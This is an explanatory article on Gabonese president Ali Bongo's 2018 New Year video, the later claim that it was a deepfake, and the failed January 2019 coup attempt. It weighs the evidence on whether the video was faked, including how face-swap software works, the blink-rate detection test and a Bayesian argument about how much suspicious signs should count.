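# Ali Bongo's New Year video, the deepfake claim and Gabon's 2019 coup attempt

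## An absent president and a new kind of fake, 2016 to December 2018

On 31 December 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared stiff in a recorded New Year address. The public had not seen him in person since he had a stroke in October. Some of his critics called the video a deepfake, which is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A week later, a group of soldiers said on state radio that the address had "reinforced doubts" about his ability to govern, DW reported in *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). Their coup attempt collapsed within hours. Later accounts often say that a deepfake set off the coup attempt, which combines three separate claims: that the video was fake, that people believed it was fake, and that this belief moved the soldiers to act.

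### The Bongo family and the 2016 election

Gabon is an oil-producing former French colony in Central Africa. Omar Bongo became its president in 1967 and died in office in 2009. His son Ali won the disputed election that followed and stood again in August 2016 against Jean Ping, a veteran of the United Nations and the African Union.

According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Rapport final*, the official count put Bongo 5,594 votes ahead, with 49.80% to Ping's 48.23%. Bongo's lead depended on one province, Haut-Ogooué, where the interior ministry announced a turnout of 99.93%, with 95.47% of the votes for Bongo. Turnout in the rest of the country was 54.24%. The observers also noticed that the abstentions and spoiled ballots in one of the province's 15 local commissions outnumbered those announced for all 15.

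Protesters burned part of the National Assembly, security forces stormed Ping's headquarters, and estimates of the dead ranged from 5 to 100. The Constitutional Court upheld the result. The observers wrote that it granted none of the challengers' requests but annulled most of the polling-station records that Bongo's side had contested. So by 2018 the opposition had a documented reason to distrust the government's announcements and the court, both of which everyone soon had to rely on because of the president's illness.

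### Why the president's health decided who held power

The Gabonese state could do very little without the president. Under the constitution as parliament revised it in January 2018 (Journal Officiel de la République Gabonaise, *Loi n°001/2018 du 12 janvier 2018 portant révision de la Constitution*, 2018), he was the supreme holder of executive power, appointed and dismissed the vice-president and the prime minister, and had direct authority over defence and security. The revision removed a provision, found in Constitute's English version of the older text, *Gabon 1991 (rev. 2011)*, that he share executive power with the prime minister. Only the president could call a cabinet meeting, and the vice-president needed his express authorisation to chair one.

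Article 13 of Gabon's constitution applied if the presidency fell vacant or the president became permanently incapacitated. The cabinet could, by an absolute majority, ask the Constitutional Court to confirm the vacancy or incapacity. If the cabinet did not ask, the leadership of the two chambers of parliament could. The president of the Senate would then become interim president but could not stand in the next election, which would be held 30 to 60 days later.

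This timetable was frightening for the ruling party, which had won the last presidential election by 5,594 votes and had no obvious successor to Bongo. The political analyst Louis Kemayou told DW in November 2018 that none of Bongo's children was influential enough to claim the presidency. The party also couldn't count on unity among its leaders. The Egmont Institute's *Tensions running high in Gabon* mentions reports of rivalry between Bongo's chief of staff and Bongo's half-brother, who ran intelligence.

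The Constitutional Court changed the rule. On 13 November 2018 it registered a request from the prime minister, Emmanuel Issoze Ngondet, who said that urgent business was waiting, that only the president could convene the cabinet, and that the president was "temporarily unavailable" for health reasons. The court answered the next day in a ruling that the Gabonese newspaper L'Union printed as *Décision N°219/CC du 14 novembre 2018* (2018). The judges held that Article 13 dealt only with permanent loss and so had a gap, which they filled by adding a paragraph. During a "temporary unavailability" of the president for any reason, the vice-president or the prime minister could now exercise some of his functions, each time with the court's special authorisation. The judges then authorised the vice-president, Pierre-Claver Maganga Moussavou, to chair one cabinet meeting on a fixed agenda.

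The interim presidency and the 60-day limit therefore remained law. But the government could now carry on without triggering them, and the new paragraph had no time limit.

Telesphore Ondo, a constitutional specialist, defended the ruling as lawful in New Vision's *Gabon's constitutional court intervenes over Bongo's absence*, arguing that the court had the power to interpret the constitution and regulate the institutions. The law on the court does let it interpret in cases of "doubt or gap". Opposition politicians replied, in ISS Today's *Gabon’s Constitutional Court again protects the ruling party* (2018), that only a referendum or a vote of both chambers could amend the text, and writing a new paragraph into an article does look more like amendment than interpretation. One of them, Jean-Gaspard Ntoutoume Ayi, said the government had in effect admitted the president's incapacity while refusing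 to apply the article written for it. GhanaWeb's *Gabon approves constitutional change if president incapacitated* (2020) reports that parliament voted in December 2020 to hand an incapacitated president's powers to the speakers of the two chambers and the defence minister.

In late 2018, though, Bongo's circle could keep power without an election only as long as his absence seemed "temporary" and he appeared to be recovering. The government therefore had a strong reason to produce proof-of-life videos, which are released to show that an absent leader is alive and able to govern, and everyone else had reason to examine them closely.

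### The illness and the official statements

Bongo had travelled to Riyadh for a Saudi investment conference but missed a panel he was due to join on Wednesday 24 October. According to Town Press' *Gabon president hospitalised in Riyadh Saudi Arabia* (2018), the Saudi state news agency reported that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had visited him in hospital, and Gabon's presidency told the French agency AFP that he was tired and that it was "nothing serious".

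On 27 October, the Cameroonian television channel Vision 4 reported that Bongo was dead. The next day, his spokesman, Ike Ngouoni, said that the doctors had found "severe fatigue" and called for vigilance against "fake news" (South China Morning Post, 2018). Gabon banned Vision 4 for six months. According to TimesLIVE's *Gabon leader has stroke, government claims it's fatigue* (2018), a medical source and a diplomatic source said on 29 October that the president had suffered a stroke, but Ngouoni denied it.

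The presidency made its next statement nearly two weeks later, on 11 November. The EastAfrican's *Gabon presidency admits leader Bongo seriously ill* (2018) reports that Ngouoni quoted a medical bulletin about "bleeding" that had required surgical care, and said that Bongo was "recovering most of his functions". He still did not name the illness, and he maintained that Bongo "continues to perform his duties". Two days later, the prime minister told the Constitutional Court that the president could not perform them. The same week, the media regulator suspended the newspaper *L'Aube* for three months for describing the country as on "autopilot", and barred its editor from working for six months.

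On 28 November the government announced that Bongo was "in full possession of all his faculties" and would move to Morocco, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Washington Times (2018). He left Riyadh that night and reached a hospital in Rabat the next morning, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Gabon president in Morocco to convalesce* (2018).

The first video of Bongo during his absence appeared on 3 December. The Standard's *Gabon president appears in video after long medical absence* describes a short, silent clip in which he sits beside King Mohammed VI of Morocco and sips what looks like a glass of milk. The right side of his face is hidden from the camera. Senior Gabonese officials visited him the next day, and a second silent clip followed, again showing only his left profile. Modern Ghana's *Video of Gabon's ailing president raises more questions* recounts that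 viewers of the first clip also noticed a table that disappears within seconds. A cut between two shots would explain this. Douglas Yates, a Gabon specialist in Paris, suggested at the time that Bongo's face was half-paralysed, which would explain the camera angle. Four weeks before the New Year address, people were already searching official footage of the president for signs of trickery, though they had ordinary editing in mind.

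The vice-president gave the first official confirmation of a stroke in a speech in the southern town of Franceville on Saturday 8 December, which the press reported the next day. By then, according to VOA's *Vice President*, Bongo had left hospital for a private residence in Rabat, and the public had seen one photograph and two silent videos of him since his arrival in Morocco. The public had not heard his voice since October.

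Some well-known accounts misdate Bongo's stroke. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a much-read survey by the detection company Deeptrace, puts it in August 2018, and Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* puts it on 24 August, in Riyadh. Reporting from the time leaves no doubt that it happened in October. The conference took place that month, the hospital reports began the same week, and an AFP photograph shows Bongo voting in Libreville, the capital, on 6 October. The day is right, so "24 August" is probably a slip for 24 October that others copied.

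A second error concerns where Bongo was treated. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* both say he was treated in Saudi Arabia and London. The mention of London may have come from a November magazine report that Bongo's team had chosen the city for his convalescence. Africanews' *Gabon president to recuperate in Rabat not London* (2018) corrected that report within days. The MIT piece also describes an absence of under ten weeks as "much of 2018". This matters more than the wrong city because it makes the suspicion look slower to build than it was.

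### Rumours of death and of a double

Gabonese who thought their president might be dead had a precedent. On 8 June 2009, the prime minister told reporters at a clinic in Barcelona that Omar Bongo was "alive and well" (Capital FM, *Gabon PM denies Bongo is dead*). Hours later, the prime minister announced his death. Officials had first denied that Omar Bongo was in hospital, then said he was there for a check-up, according to Chicago Defender's *Gabon's president dies after 42 years in power*. Nine years later, the presidency's account of Ali Bongo's health went from "nothing serious" to fatigue to surgery in under three weeks, a pattern people remembered.

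The rumour of a body double is harder to date. Ngouoni told a news conference on 7 March 2019 that "there's no body double", according to Business Standard's *Ailing Gabon president has no 'body double'*. Morocco World News (2019) treated a story about a cloned Bongo as a hoax the same month. Both reports came two months after the coup attempt. The rumour may have spread earlier by word of mouth, but it is unsafe to assume that Gabonese believed it in December 2018.

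By then, Nigeria already had a detailed rumor that its president had been replaced. President Muhammadu Buhari spent months in Britain for medical treatment in 2017, his government would not say what was wrong with him, and a British politician tweeted condolences as if he had died. Nnamdi Kanu, a separatist leader with a radio station in London, then told listeners that a Sudanese impostor called Jubril had taken Buhari's place. New Lines Magazine's *Buhari Is Dead, but the ‘Body Double’ Conspiracy Theory Lives On* (2025) lists Kanu's evidence, which included comparisons of earlobes, nose and palm prints, along with photoshopped pictures and bogus headlines. Buhari responded to the rumor on 2 December 2018, telling Nigerians in Poland, "It's real me, I assure you," as DW reported in *Nigeria's president rejects death rumors, says he's alive* (2018).

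That was the day before Bongo's first silent video. The Nigerian story had grown out of a sick leader abroad, a secretive government and a public with old grievances, and Gabon had all of these too. Such a story could spread in either country without AI. The Buhari story was already six years old when a manipulated clip of Joe Biden became part of it in 2023. The story continued after Buhari died in July 2025, because some Nigerians believed the news was about the impostor's death.

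### What a deepfake was in 2018

In Gabon, AI gave an old suspicion a new name, "deepfake", which was barely a year old. Ajder and colleagues trace the word to a Reddit user who opened a forum under that name on 2 November 2017 for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the code was already public and other programmers kept improving it. Deeptrace counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018. When it counted again in 2019, 96% were pornographic, and more than 90% of the deepfakes on YouTube showed Westerners. At the end of 2018, people in Libreville who knew of deepfakes at all had probably read about them but never seen one of an African politician.

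The most common method was the face swap, which puts one person's face on another person's body in existing footage. To put person A's face on an actor, B, the maker gathers hundreds or thousands of pictures of both people, usually by splitting videos into frames. Software then finds the face in each picture, turns it upright and crops it to a small square.

The maker then trains a neural network made of an encoder, which squeezes a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into a picture. A and B share one encoder, E, but each has a decoder of their own, D_A and D_B. Training adjusts all three so that each face comes out looking as it went in, that is, so that the total of

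|x_A − D_A(E(x_A))| + |x_B − D_B(E(x_B))|

over all the pictures x_A of A and x_B of B is as small as possible. Because one encoder has to serve both people, its numbers come to describe what any face can share with another, such as the tilt of the head, the expression and the light. What is peculiar to A's face ends up in A's decoder.

The software swaps the faces by deliberately using the wrong decoder. It encodes a frame of B and decodes it with D_A. The result, D_A(E(x_B)), is A's face with B's expression. The software pastes this over B's face, matches the skin tone, softens the edge, and repeats the process for every frame of the film.

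A decoder trained without pictures of A from the side, or laughing, draws those badly. Bongo had given televised speeches for nine years as president, so there was plenty of material to train one on. Technical skill was more of an obstacle. Ajder and colleagues found in 2019 that many of the available programs still required some knowledge of programming and a powerful graphics processor, although step-by-step tutorials existed. People without either could pay an online service to make the video. One service needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing, and the cheapest charged $2.99 a video. A government could certainly have made a deepfake or paid for one.

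A face swap, however, changes little besides the face. The body, the hands and usually the hair belong to whoever sat in front of the camera, and the voice has to come from an impersonator, old recordings cut together, or voice cloning. Ajder and colleagues found only one downloadable program for voice cloning in 2019. Bongo's staff would still have had to find a body double to fake a presidential address this way.

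## The New Year address and the coup attempt of 7 January 2019

### The address

Bongo recorded his New Year address in Rabat, at the Gabonese embassy according to Financial Afrik's *Gabon coup d'Etat en cours minute après minute* (2019). When the presidency released it on 31 December, Gabonese heard his voice for the first time since October. In the video, he sits in front of a coral-pink backdrop, and the picture cuts between two frontal camera angles. Mother Jones gives the length as two minutes, and Al Bawaba's *A Military Coup in Gabon Inspired by a Potential Deepfake Video* (2019) as three. Two minutes is probably closer, because the text in L'Union's *Discours de présentation des vœux à la Nation* (2019) runs to about 240 words, which take two minutes at an ordinary speaking pace.

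Most of the speech was routine. Bongo wished his compatriots health and prosperity, mentioned the budget measures of 2018 and called the nation "one and indivisible". About a third of the speech was about his health. He said he had been through "a difficult period", without naming the stroke, and thanked God, his family and the public for their support. He told viewers that, as they could see, he was better and would be back with them very soon.

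Reporters disagreed about how he looked. Mail & Guardian's *Bongo speaks for first time after stroke* (2019) describes him seated at a table, with his lower body out of view, speaking "seemingly effortlessly" and moving his head and hands slightly. A week later, AFP's *Gabon foils coup attempt, with ailing president out of country* (2019) reported that critics had noticed slurred speech and a stiff right hand. A Reuters report in Oman Observer's *Gabon thwarts military coup during president’s absence* (2019) describes him as slurring and apparently unable to move his right arm. These are common effects of a stroke. The silent clips from December had already been filmed with the right side of his face away from the camera.

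Bongo's spokesman, Ike Ngouoni, called the speech "proof" that the president had fully recovered. When L'Union asked him why it was so short, he said Bongo had not been trying to convince anyone of anything. Later in the same interview, he again cited the 31 December speech as proof. Three opposition leaders had asked for independent doctors to visit Rabat, which would have provided stronger evidence.

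### Who called it a deepfake, and when

The first recorded complaints were about illness and public relations. In an interview that L'Union printed on 3 January, the journalist told Ngouoni that some people saw the address as a mere "communication operation" to reassure the country. The AFP and Reuters reports of 7 January mention Bongo's slurring and stiffness but no suspicion of forgery.

The earliest known use of the word "deepfake" for the video is by the Gabonese news site Gabon Review, which asked "Was it a deepfake?" in January 2019. Internet Without Borders, a Paris-based digital-rights organisation, quoted the question later that year without giving the day, so it may have been published before or after the coup attempt. Julie Owono, the organisation's director, said in a Mother Jones article that critics on Twitter had also pointed to signs of a deepfake, but she didn't date their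 posts. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo in two elections, made the accusation under his own name in the same article in March, more than two months after the coup attempt.

There is no known dated use of the word "deepfake" about the video from before 7 January. Someone may well have used it during that first week, since the word was already in circulation and the video was on Facebook. But talk of a deepfake could have prompted the soldiers to act only if it reached them within seven days, and nobody has documented that it did.

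Other viewers distrusted the two-minute speech without thinking it was a deepfake. Marc Ona Essangui, a prominent environmental activist, told Mother Jones that the man on screen really was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the changes in his face and speech. He still thought the government was hiding an illness that might make the president unfit to serve. Some people suspected a human impostor. The Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* quotes a December 2019 interview in which Owono described that suspicion. Her own theory, in The Ballot's *Don't Trust Your Eyes, Don't Trust Your Ears*, was that Bongo might really have been speaking, but that someone had altered the recording. Some viewers found his speech too slurred, but she was suspicious because he did not stutter, which people often do after a stroke.

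Nobody seems to have measured how many Gabonese held each view. Al Bawaba wrote in May 2019 that "many in Gabon" thought the video was faked or manipulated, but much of the international coverage goes back to Owono's organisation. It brought the controversy to Mother Jones, took part in the magazine's investigation and reported the doubts to Facebook, which according to Owono never responded officially. Some of those who spread doubt were also campaigning against Bongo. An episode of the American radio programme Radiolab (Adler, 2019) followed activists abroad who used tweets, videos and the resulting uncertainty to troll him, so their posts are poor evidence of what people in Libreville sincerely believed.

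### The morning of 7 January

Early on Monday 7 January, a handful of soldiers seized the state broadcaster's building in Libreville. L'Union (2019) reported that the public prosecutor later counted six, two of whom died. Their leader, 26-year-old Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said on air that he was deputy commander of the Republican Guard, the elite force that protects the president. According to the prosecutor, he held a much smaller post, deputy commander of the Guard's honour company.

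The sources disagree about the time of the broadcast. Reuters puts it at 4:30 a.m. and AFP at 6:30. Internet Without Borders' *Coup attempt and internet shutdown in Gabon* reports that the soldiers took the station at about 4:30 GMT, which is 5:30 in Gabon. Reuters may have given GMT as local time, or the soldiers may have read the message more than once. A video on social media shows Ondo Obiang in fatigues and a green beret, reading the message in a radio studio with two armed soldiers behind him. He told listeners to stop eating and drinking, wake their neighbours and take control of the streets.

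Only about 300 supporters gathered outside the station, where loyal soldiers fired tear gas at them. In a poor district nearby, dozens of young people burned a car and tyres. Most people in the city stayed at home. The plotters' own force, the Republican Guard, surrounded the building and blocked the road with armoured vehicles. According to the Egmont Institute, the plotters did not control the Guard's weapons, and no other armed action followed.

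Financial Afrik's running log, converted here to local time, reports what followed. At 7:18 Radio Gabon's signal went dead, there was sporadic shooting, and all roads to the presidential palace were closed. At about 9:30 the army's general staff met senior officials at the National Assembly, including the president of the Constitutional Court, Bongo's chief of staff, and Bongo's half-brother Frédéric, who ran intelligence. The soldiers had summoned public figures from several camps to the same building to prepare a transitional council. By 10:05 a government spokesman had announced that the gendarmerie's intervention unit had stormed the station and arrested four of the soldiers, and that a fifth had fled.

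The gendarmes killed two soldiers and freed the station's employees, whom the plotters had held hostage. According to the presidency's account, reported by AFP, they also captured Ondo Obiang in the building. But the government had told DW that he was on the run, and Financial Afrik reported that security forces did not arrest him until about 1:30 p.m., when they found him under a bed in a house near the station.

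The internet also failed that morning. NetBlocks (2019), a connectivity monitor, recorded a nationwide outage, a brief partial return after the government had reportedly put down the uprising, and a full return only on Tuesday, 28 hours after the outage began. NetBlocks could not tell at first whether the soldiers or the civilian authorities were responsible. In *Gabon shuts down the internet and broadcasting services following coup attempt* (2019), the Committee to Protect Journalists blames the government. The timing supports this, because the outage lasted about a day after the plotters lost the only building they held.

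### The soldiers' statement

Financial Afrik published the soldiers' full statement in French. It is about the New Year address from its first substantive sentence. Reading it, Ondo Obiang said that Bongo had meant to close the debate on his health but had instead reinforced doubts about his ability to carry the "heavy responsibilities" of a president. He then accused diehards in power of using Bongo as an object by "putting on show a sick man" who had lost several physical and mental faculties. He called the speech a sorry spectacle that shamed Gabon before the world.

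The statement's complaint is about a real recording, and it makes sense only if the man at the table was Bongo and was visibly unwell. The closest the text comes to alleging fakery is the phrase "manoeuvres of manipulation and theatricality". In context, "manipulation" means the handling of the president by the people around him, though a reader who already knows the deepfake story may take it to mean the picture was altered. The statement never mentions a double, an impostor, a montage or a false image, and it calls the broadcast a "message" and a "speech", as one would call any genuine address.

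Ondo Obiang also accused the senior officers of looking on as accomplices and putting their own interests first. He said that the movement would stop a "confiscation of power" by those who had young Gabonese murdered on the night of 31 August 2016, after the disputed election, with the support of "illegitimate and illegal" institutions. A national restoration council would then lead a transition. He named the people he wanted at the National Assembly to help prepare it. They included a general, trade unionists and opposition figures, but also the secretary-general of the ruling party and Lucie Milebou Aubusson, the president of the Senate, who would have become interim president under Article 13 of the constitution.

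The statement ends by ordering soldiers in barracks to get weapons and ammunition by any means, and others to seize armouries, checkpoints and airports. These orders fit the Egmont Institute's point about weapons, since the plotters were asking their listeners for the force they lacked.

Owono later gave a different account of the soldiers' reasons. She told The Ballot that they came from the presidential guard and so knew the president, and that they had said they "didn't recognize the person that they saw on TV". The published statement does not say this, and her own organisation had quoted the passage about the sick man in 2019. In the same interview, she wrongly said that the plotters "were arrested and then killed". She may have been passing on something the soldiers said elsewhere, or mixing up what they said with what online critics said.

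It would have been odd for the soldiers to believe the video was fake and not say so. They were trying to start an uprising in the city in one morning, and the most damaging charge they could have made was that an impostor had taken the president's place. The charge would have carried weight coming from Bongo's own guards.

### What moved the soldiers

Ondo Obiang gave another explanation at his trial in June 2021. No journalists were present when he testified, so L'Union (2021) relies on an account from the group SOS Prisonniers Gabon. He reportedly told the court that soon after Bongo's stroke he had noticed arms being moved and mercenaries in the country, and had concluded that people in the president's circle wanted to take power. He described his own action as a counter-attack, according to the group. AFP's *Alleged Gabonese putschists accuse brother of president* (2021) reports that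 the defendants named Frédéric Bongo as the man they had meant to stop. The court refused to summon him.

The defendants faced life imprisonment, so they had good reason to present themselves as the president's protectors. Their lawyer said they had total confidence in Bongo, which is hard to reconcile with a broadcast that described him as mentally diminished. But the mercenary claim predated the trial. On the day of the coup attempt, Financial Afrik mentioned a recent report in the newsletter *La Lettre du Continent* that Gabonese intelligence had intercepted an alleged group of French mercenaries. The accusation that the people around a sick president were taking his power for themselves also appears in both the 2019 statement and the 2021 testimony. If the testimony is true, Ondo Obiang became suspicious in the autumn, before the New Year video existed.

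Other grievances were older still. The statement mentions the killings of 2016 but not the economy, although DW reported rising unemployment, austerity and repeated strikes since 2015, with about a third of the population below the poverty line. A survey that the Egmont Institute cites found that only one in ten Gabonese were satisfied with the status quo, but a large majority rejected military rule. This opposition to military rule may help explain why a message so critical of the government brought so few people onto the streets.

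In *Did the Zimbabwe Coup Encourage Gabon’s Plotters?*, Powell and Chacha (2019) looked abroad to explain why junior officers thought they could succeed. They argued that coups had become rarer in Africa partly because foreign governments and the African Union had become more likely to punish them. But in 2017 Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe, an ageing ruler with a record of manipulated elections, and the African Union implicitly endorsed the result. Plotters in Gabon could have hoped for the same tolerance if they targeted an ailing president and promised democracy.

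The statement did promise a transition, which fits the comparison with Zimbabwe. But Powell and Chacha, both political scientists, acknowledged that very little was known about the plotters' motives, and Ondo Obiang did not mention Zimbabwe. The comparison is also weak militarily, because army commanders removed Mugabe, while Ondo Obiang had a few men in a radio station. If he expected the African Union to stay silent, he was mistaken, since it condemned the attempt that same morning. Zimbabwe's example may have made a coup look less risky, but it gave nobody in Gabon a reason to want one. As possible reasons, Powell and Chacha mentioned Bongo's failing health and a speech, "slurred at times", that did not inspire confidence, but they did not mention a deepfake.

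Even if the video had been clearly authentic, with Bongo speaking live beside a doctor and a foreign head of state, the soldiers could still have made every complaint in their statement if he had been just as slurred and stiff. They could have said that he was unfit, that his entourage was exhibiting him and that the generals were letting it happen. Their case might even have been stronger, because nobody could have blamed poor editing for the way he looked. A video of a plainly healthy president would have hurt their case far more, since it would have removed the first charge in their statement.

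The address probably mattered. Ondo Obiang put it first among his complaints, and it gave him a recent, public example of what he was complaining about. Internet Without Borders calls the video "one of the triggers" of the coup attempt, which is fair if it means what viewers saw of Bongo's condition. But there is another possible explanation for the timing. Gabon was expecting a new government on 11 January, four days later, and the soldiers may have wanted to act before Bongo's circle renewed its hold on the state. The attempt can be explained without assuming that the soldiers believed the video was a deepfake, and no known evidence from them suggests that they did.

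### Censorship, trial and amnesty

Bongo flew to Libreville for the new government's inauguration on 15 January. The ceremony was closed to the press and the public, and he returned to Morocco the same evening, so most Gabonese saw nothing new that could have answered the doubts about the video.

The authorities then made it harder to discuss Bongo's health. On 12 August 2019, Paulette Ayo Mba, who headed the Libreville Court of Appeal, admitted a petition for a medical examination of the president. The justice ministry suspended her five days before the next hearing, according to Africanews' *Gabonese judge sitting on Bongo's medical eligibility case suspended* (2019). Internet Without Borders reports that Radio France Internationale's correspondent lost his accreditation after describing Bongo's condition at a parade on 17 August. It also reports that in September the government threatened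 the news agency Bloomberg with legal action for reporting that Bongo was in hospital in Britain.

The media regulator also suspended Gabon Review for three months, leaving people in Gabon with fewer ways to check whether the president was well. It kept blocking the site afterwards because Gabon Review had continued to publish during the suspension. A staff member told Reporters Without Borders that the site had lost more than half of its 45,000 daily visitors (*Gabonese journalist could spend New Year’s Eve in prison*, 2019).

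Nine defendants went before a special military court in Libreville on 18 June 2021. Prosecutors sought life imprisonment for Ondo Obiang and his men. Their lawyer argued that urging citizens to look more closely at the political elite's behaviour was a breach of public order, not a coup. L'Union (2021) reported that on 1 July the court sentenced Ondo Obiang, Dimitri Nze Mekome and Estimé Bidima Manongo to 15 years, expelled them from the forces and ordered them to pay 31 million CFA francs in damages, about $56,000. The court acquitted the other six, five of them police officers or gendarmes, according to Daily Monitor's *Three soldiers behind Gabon's failed 2019 coup jailed for 15 years*. The only plotters known to have died are the two whom the security forces shot during the attempt.

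Bongo stayed in office until 30 August 2023, when soldiers under General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of the Republican Guard, removed him just after another disputed election. Ifri (2023), a French research institute, put the Guard's strength at about 2,500, so these plotters had the force that Ondo Obiang had lacked. They placed Bongo under house arrest and accused members of his circle of offences including forging his signature, L'Union (2023) reported. The idea that others were governing in the sick president's name had persisted after the argument about the video. Bongo and his family left for Angola in May 2025, according to the BBC's *Gabon's ousted president and family freed after two years*.

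On 12 August 2025, the new government declared an amnesty covering both its own 2023 coup and the 2019 attempt. Africanews' *Gabon amnesty granted for 2023 coup and 2019 conspiracy attempts* (2025) lists all three convicted soldiers among the beneficiaries. International IDEA's *Government grants general amnesty to participants in 2019 and 2023 coups* (2025) reports that Ondo Obiang left prison on 30 August, two years to the day after Bongo's fall. An opinion article, AfricaLog's *Gabon : À quoi ressemblerait le Gabon aujourd’hui* (2026), cites the welcome he received that day as a sign that many soldiers admire him.

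## Was the video a deepfake? What the examinations found

The soldiers treated the man in the New Year address as Bongo. Critics who called the video a deepfake pointed to four signs: he rarely blinked, his eyes moved out of step with his jaw, the upper part of his face hardly moved, and he did not sound like himself. The signs were real enough, but their cause is disputed. The Mother Jones reporter agreed with the politician Bruno Ben Moubamba that the face and eyes looked "immobile" and that the eyes and jaw were out of sync.

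### The signs and their possible causes

Moubamba thought that software had fused parts of several faces into one, which would explain why the eyes and jaw did not match. But a face swap would not normally cause that mismatch. For *In Ictu Oculi* (2018), Li, Chang and Lyu made 49 fake videos with face-swap software, each time pasting in a single patch that ran from the eyebrows to the bottom of the mouth. The software bases the whole patch on one frame of one actor, so the eyes and mouth should move together.

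A lip-sync deepfake fits Moubamba's description better. It changes only the mouth in genuine footage to match a new soundtrack, so the eyes still follow the old speech. Ajder and colleagues describe an art project that did this to Mark Zuckerberg and other public figures in 2019. In a lip-sync, though, the eyes blink as often as they did in the original footage, so the rare blinking suggests a different kind of forgery than the mismatch between eyes and mouth does.

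A stroke could also make the eyes and jaw look mismatched. According to *Managing Facial Palsy After Stroke*, 45% to 60% of patients with an acute stroke have some facial paralysis, which affects speech and expression. It typically weakens the lower half of one side of the face, so the mouth moves unevenly while the eyes move normally. Bongo was probably also reading his text, so his eyes would have followed the lines on a prompter or page.

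The stroke is a weaker explanation for the still upper face. Doctors traditionally learn that a stroke spares the forehead and eyelids, because both halves of the brain control them. Some patients do lose movement there, as *Analysis of Upper Facial Weakness in Central Facial Palsy* points out, but it is not the usual pattern. An MIT web page on the case also suggests make-up and cosmetic surgery, either of which could make a face look smooth and fixed, but it gives no evidence that Bongo had surgery. Video compression could have contributed too, since it discards fine detail such as small creases around the eyes. Deepfake software can also remove this detail when it softens the edges of a pasted face.

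The voice could have sounded wrong because it was forged or because Bongo was recovering from a stroke. The editing may also have contributed, since joining separate takes can change the rhythm of a speech.

The best evidence against a face swap is the appearance of Bongo's right arm and hands. A Politico article excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center describes the arm as "strangely immobile", and Al Bawaba said his hands looked glued together. A face swap leaves the arms unchanged, so the forger would have needed a double to act out weakness on the right side, even though the video was meant to show that the president had recovered. A much simpler explanation is that the man on screen had had a stroke.

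### The blink test

The idea that deepfakes rarely blink comes from Li and colleagues at the University at Albany, who published it in June 2018, six months before the address. A blink lasts between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, and a person at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, so they estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink. People seldom post those photographs, so the online pictures used to train face-swap software hardly ever show the target with closed eyes. As a result, the software tends to draw open eyes even when the actor whose face it replaces blinks.

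To count blinks automatically, Li and colleagues wrote a program that cuts the eyes out of each frame. One neural network analyzes each eye picture. A second also uses earlier frames, which helps when a picture is unclear, since an eye that has just finished blinking, for example, is probably open. They trained the program on about 2,400 still pictures and 40 short videos. In a test on ten more videos, it scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

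That score measures how well the method tells open eyes from closed ones. For telling fake videos from genuine ones, Li and colleagues reported only "promising performance" and gave no false-positive rate (the share of genuine videos wrongly marked as fake). Their illustration showed a real speaker who blinked within six seconds and a fake one who did not.

Bongo blinked about 13 times in two minutes, or once every nine seconds. Software that could not draw closed eyes would not have produced those blinks. A forger would also probably have trained the software on frames from Bongo's televised speeches, which include blinks. Even a person who blinks only 4.5 times a minute, for a quarter of a second each time, has closed eyes in about 2% of frames, so a few thousand frames would include dozens of examples.

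Mother Jones described Bongo's 6.5 blinks a minute as less than half the average, which is true when compared with people at rest or in conversation. *Analysis of blink rate patterns in normal subjects* (1997) reports that 150 healthy volunteers averaged 17 blinks a minute at rest, 26 in conversation and 4.5 while reading. If Bongo was reading, he blinked slightly more than average.

However, people may blink more when reading aloud than when reading silently. Brych, Murali and Händel (2021), in *How the motor aspect of speaking influences the blink rate*, found that the facial movements of speech themselves increase blinking, so the normal rate for a televised address could be well above 4.5 blinks a minute. But healthy people vary widely. Doughty and Naase (2006), in *Further analysis of the human spontaneous eyeblink rate*, filmed 100 healthy men sitting in silence and counted from 2.8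 to 48 blinks a minute, with an average of 13.8. Bongo's rate is low but well inside that range.

The stroke probably does not explain the rare blinking, and the prompter is a better explanation. *Spontaneous eyeblink rate in focal cerebrovascular lesions* covers 211 patients examined within two days of a stroke. In relaxed conversation they blinked 19.1 times a minute, compared with 17.3 for healthy people. A smaller comparison, *Demographics-robust spontaneous eye blinking slowing in patients with severe acquired brain injury*, found no significant difference in how often patients blinked, though their blinks were slower.

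Li and colleagues had foreseen both problems with the test, noting that politicians on film are probably reading and that skilled forgers could add realistic blinks. Blinking no longer identifies fakes. In December 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) described rapid improvements in the realism and synchronisation of synthetic video. Lyu (2025), whose group had devised the blink test, wrote the same month that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate". He expects people to depend instead on forensic software and on cryptographic signatures that record where a file came from.

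### How much a suspicious sign should count

Even in 2018, when many fakes did blink too little, the sign was weak evidence against Bongo. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

P(fake | sign) = P(sign | fake) × P(fake) ÷ [P(sign | fake) × P(fake) + P(sign | genuine) × P(genuine)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the chance that a video is fake, given that it shows the sign. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration; nobody has measured the real values for presidential addresses.

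Suppose 5% of videos like this one are fake, and in 80% of the fakes the person blinks unusually rarely. Out of 10,000 videos, 500 are fake, and 400 of those show the rare blinking. If 5% of the 9,500 genuine videos show it too, that adds 475. A video with rare blinking then has a 400 in 875 chance of being fake, or about 46%.

Now suppose that the genuine videos all show stroke patients reading aloud, and that 40% of these patients blink rarely. Rare blinking then appears in 3,800 genuine videos, and the chance that a video with this sign is fake falls to 400 in 4,200, or about 10%. The fakes are the same in both cases, but genuine videos now look suspicious more often. Critics who compared Bongo with healthy people in conversation were using the wrong figure for how often this happens.

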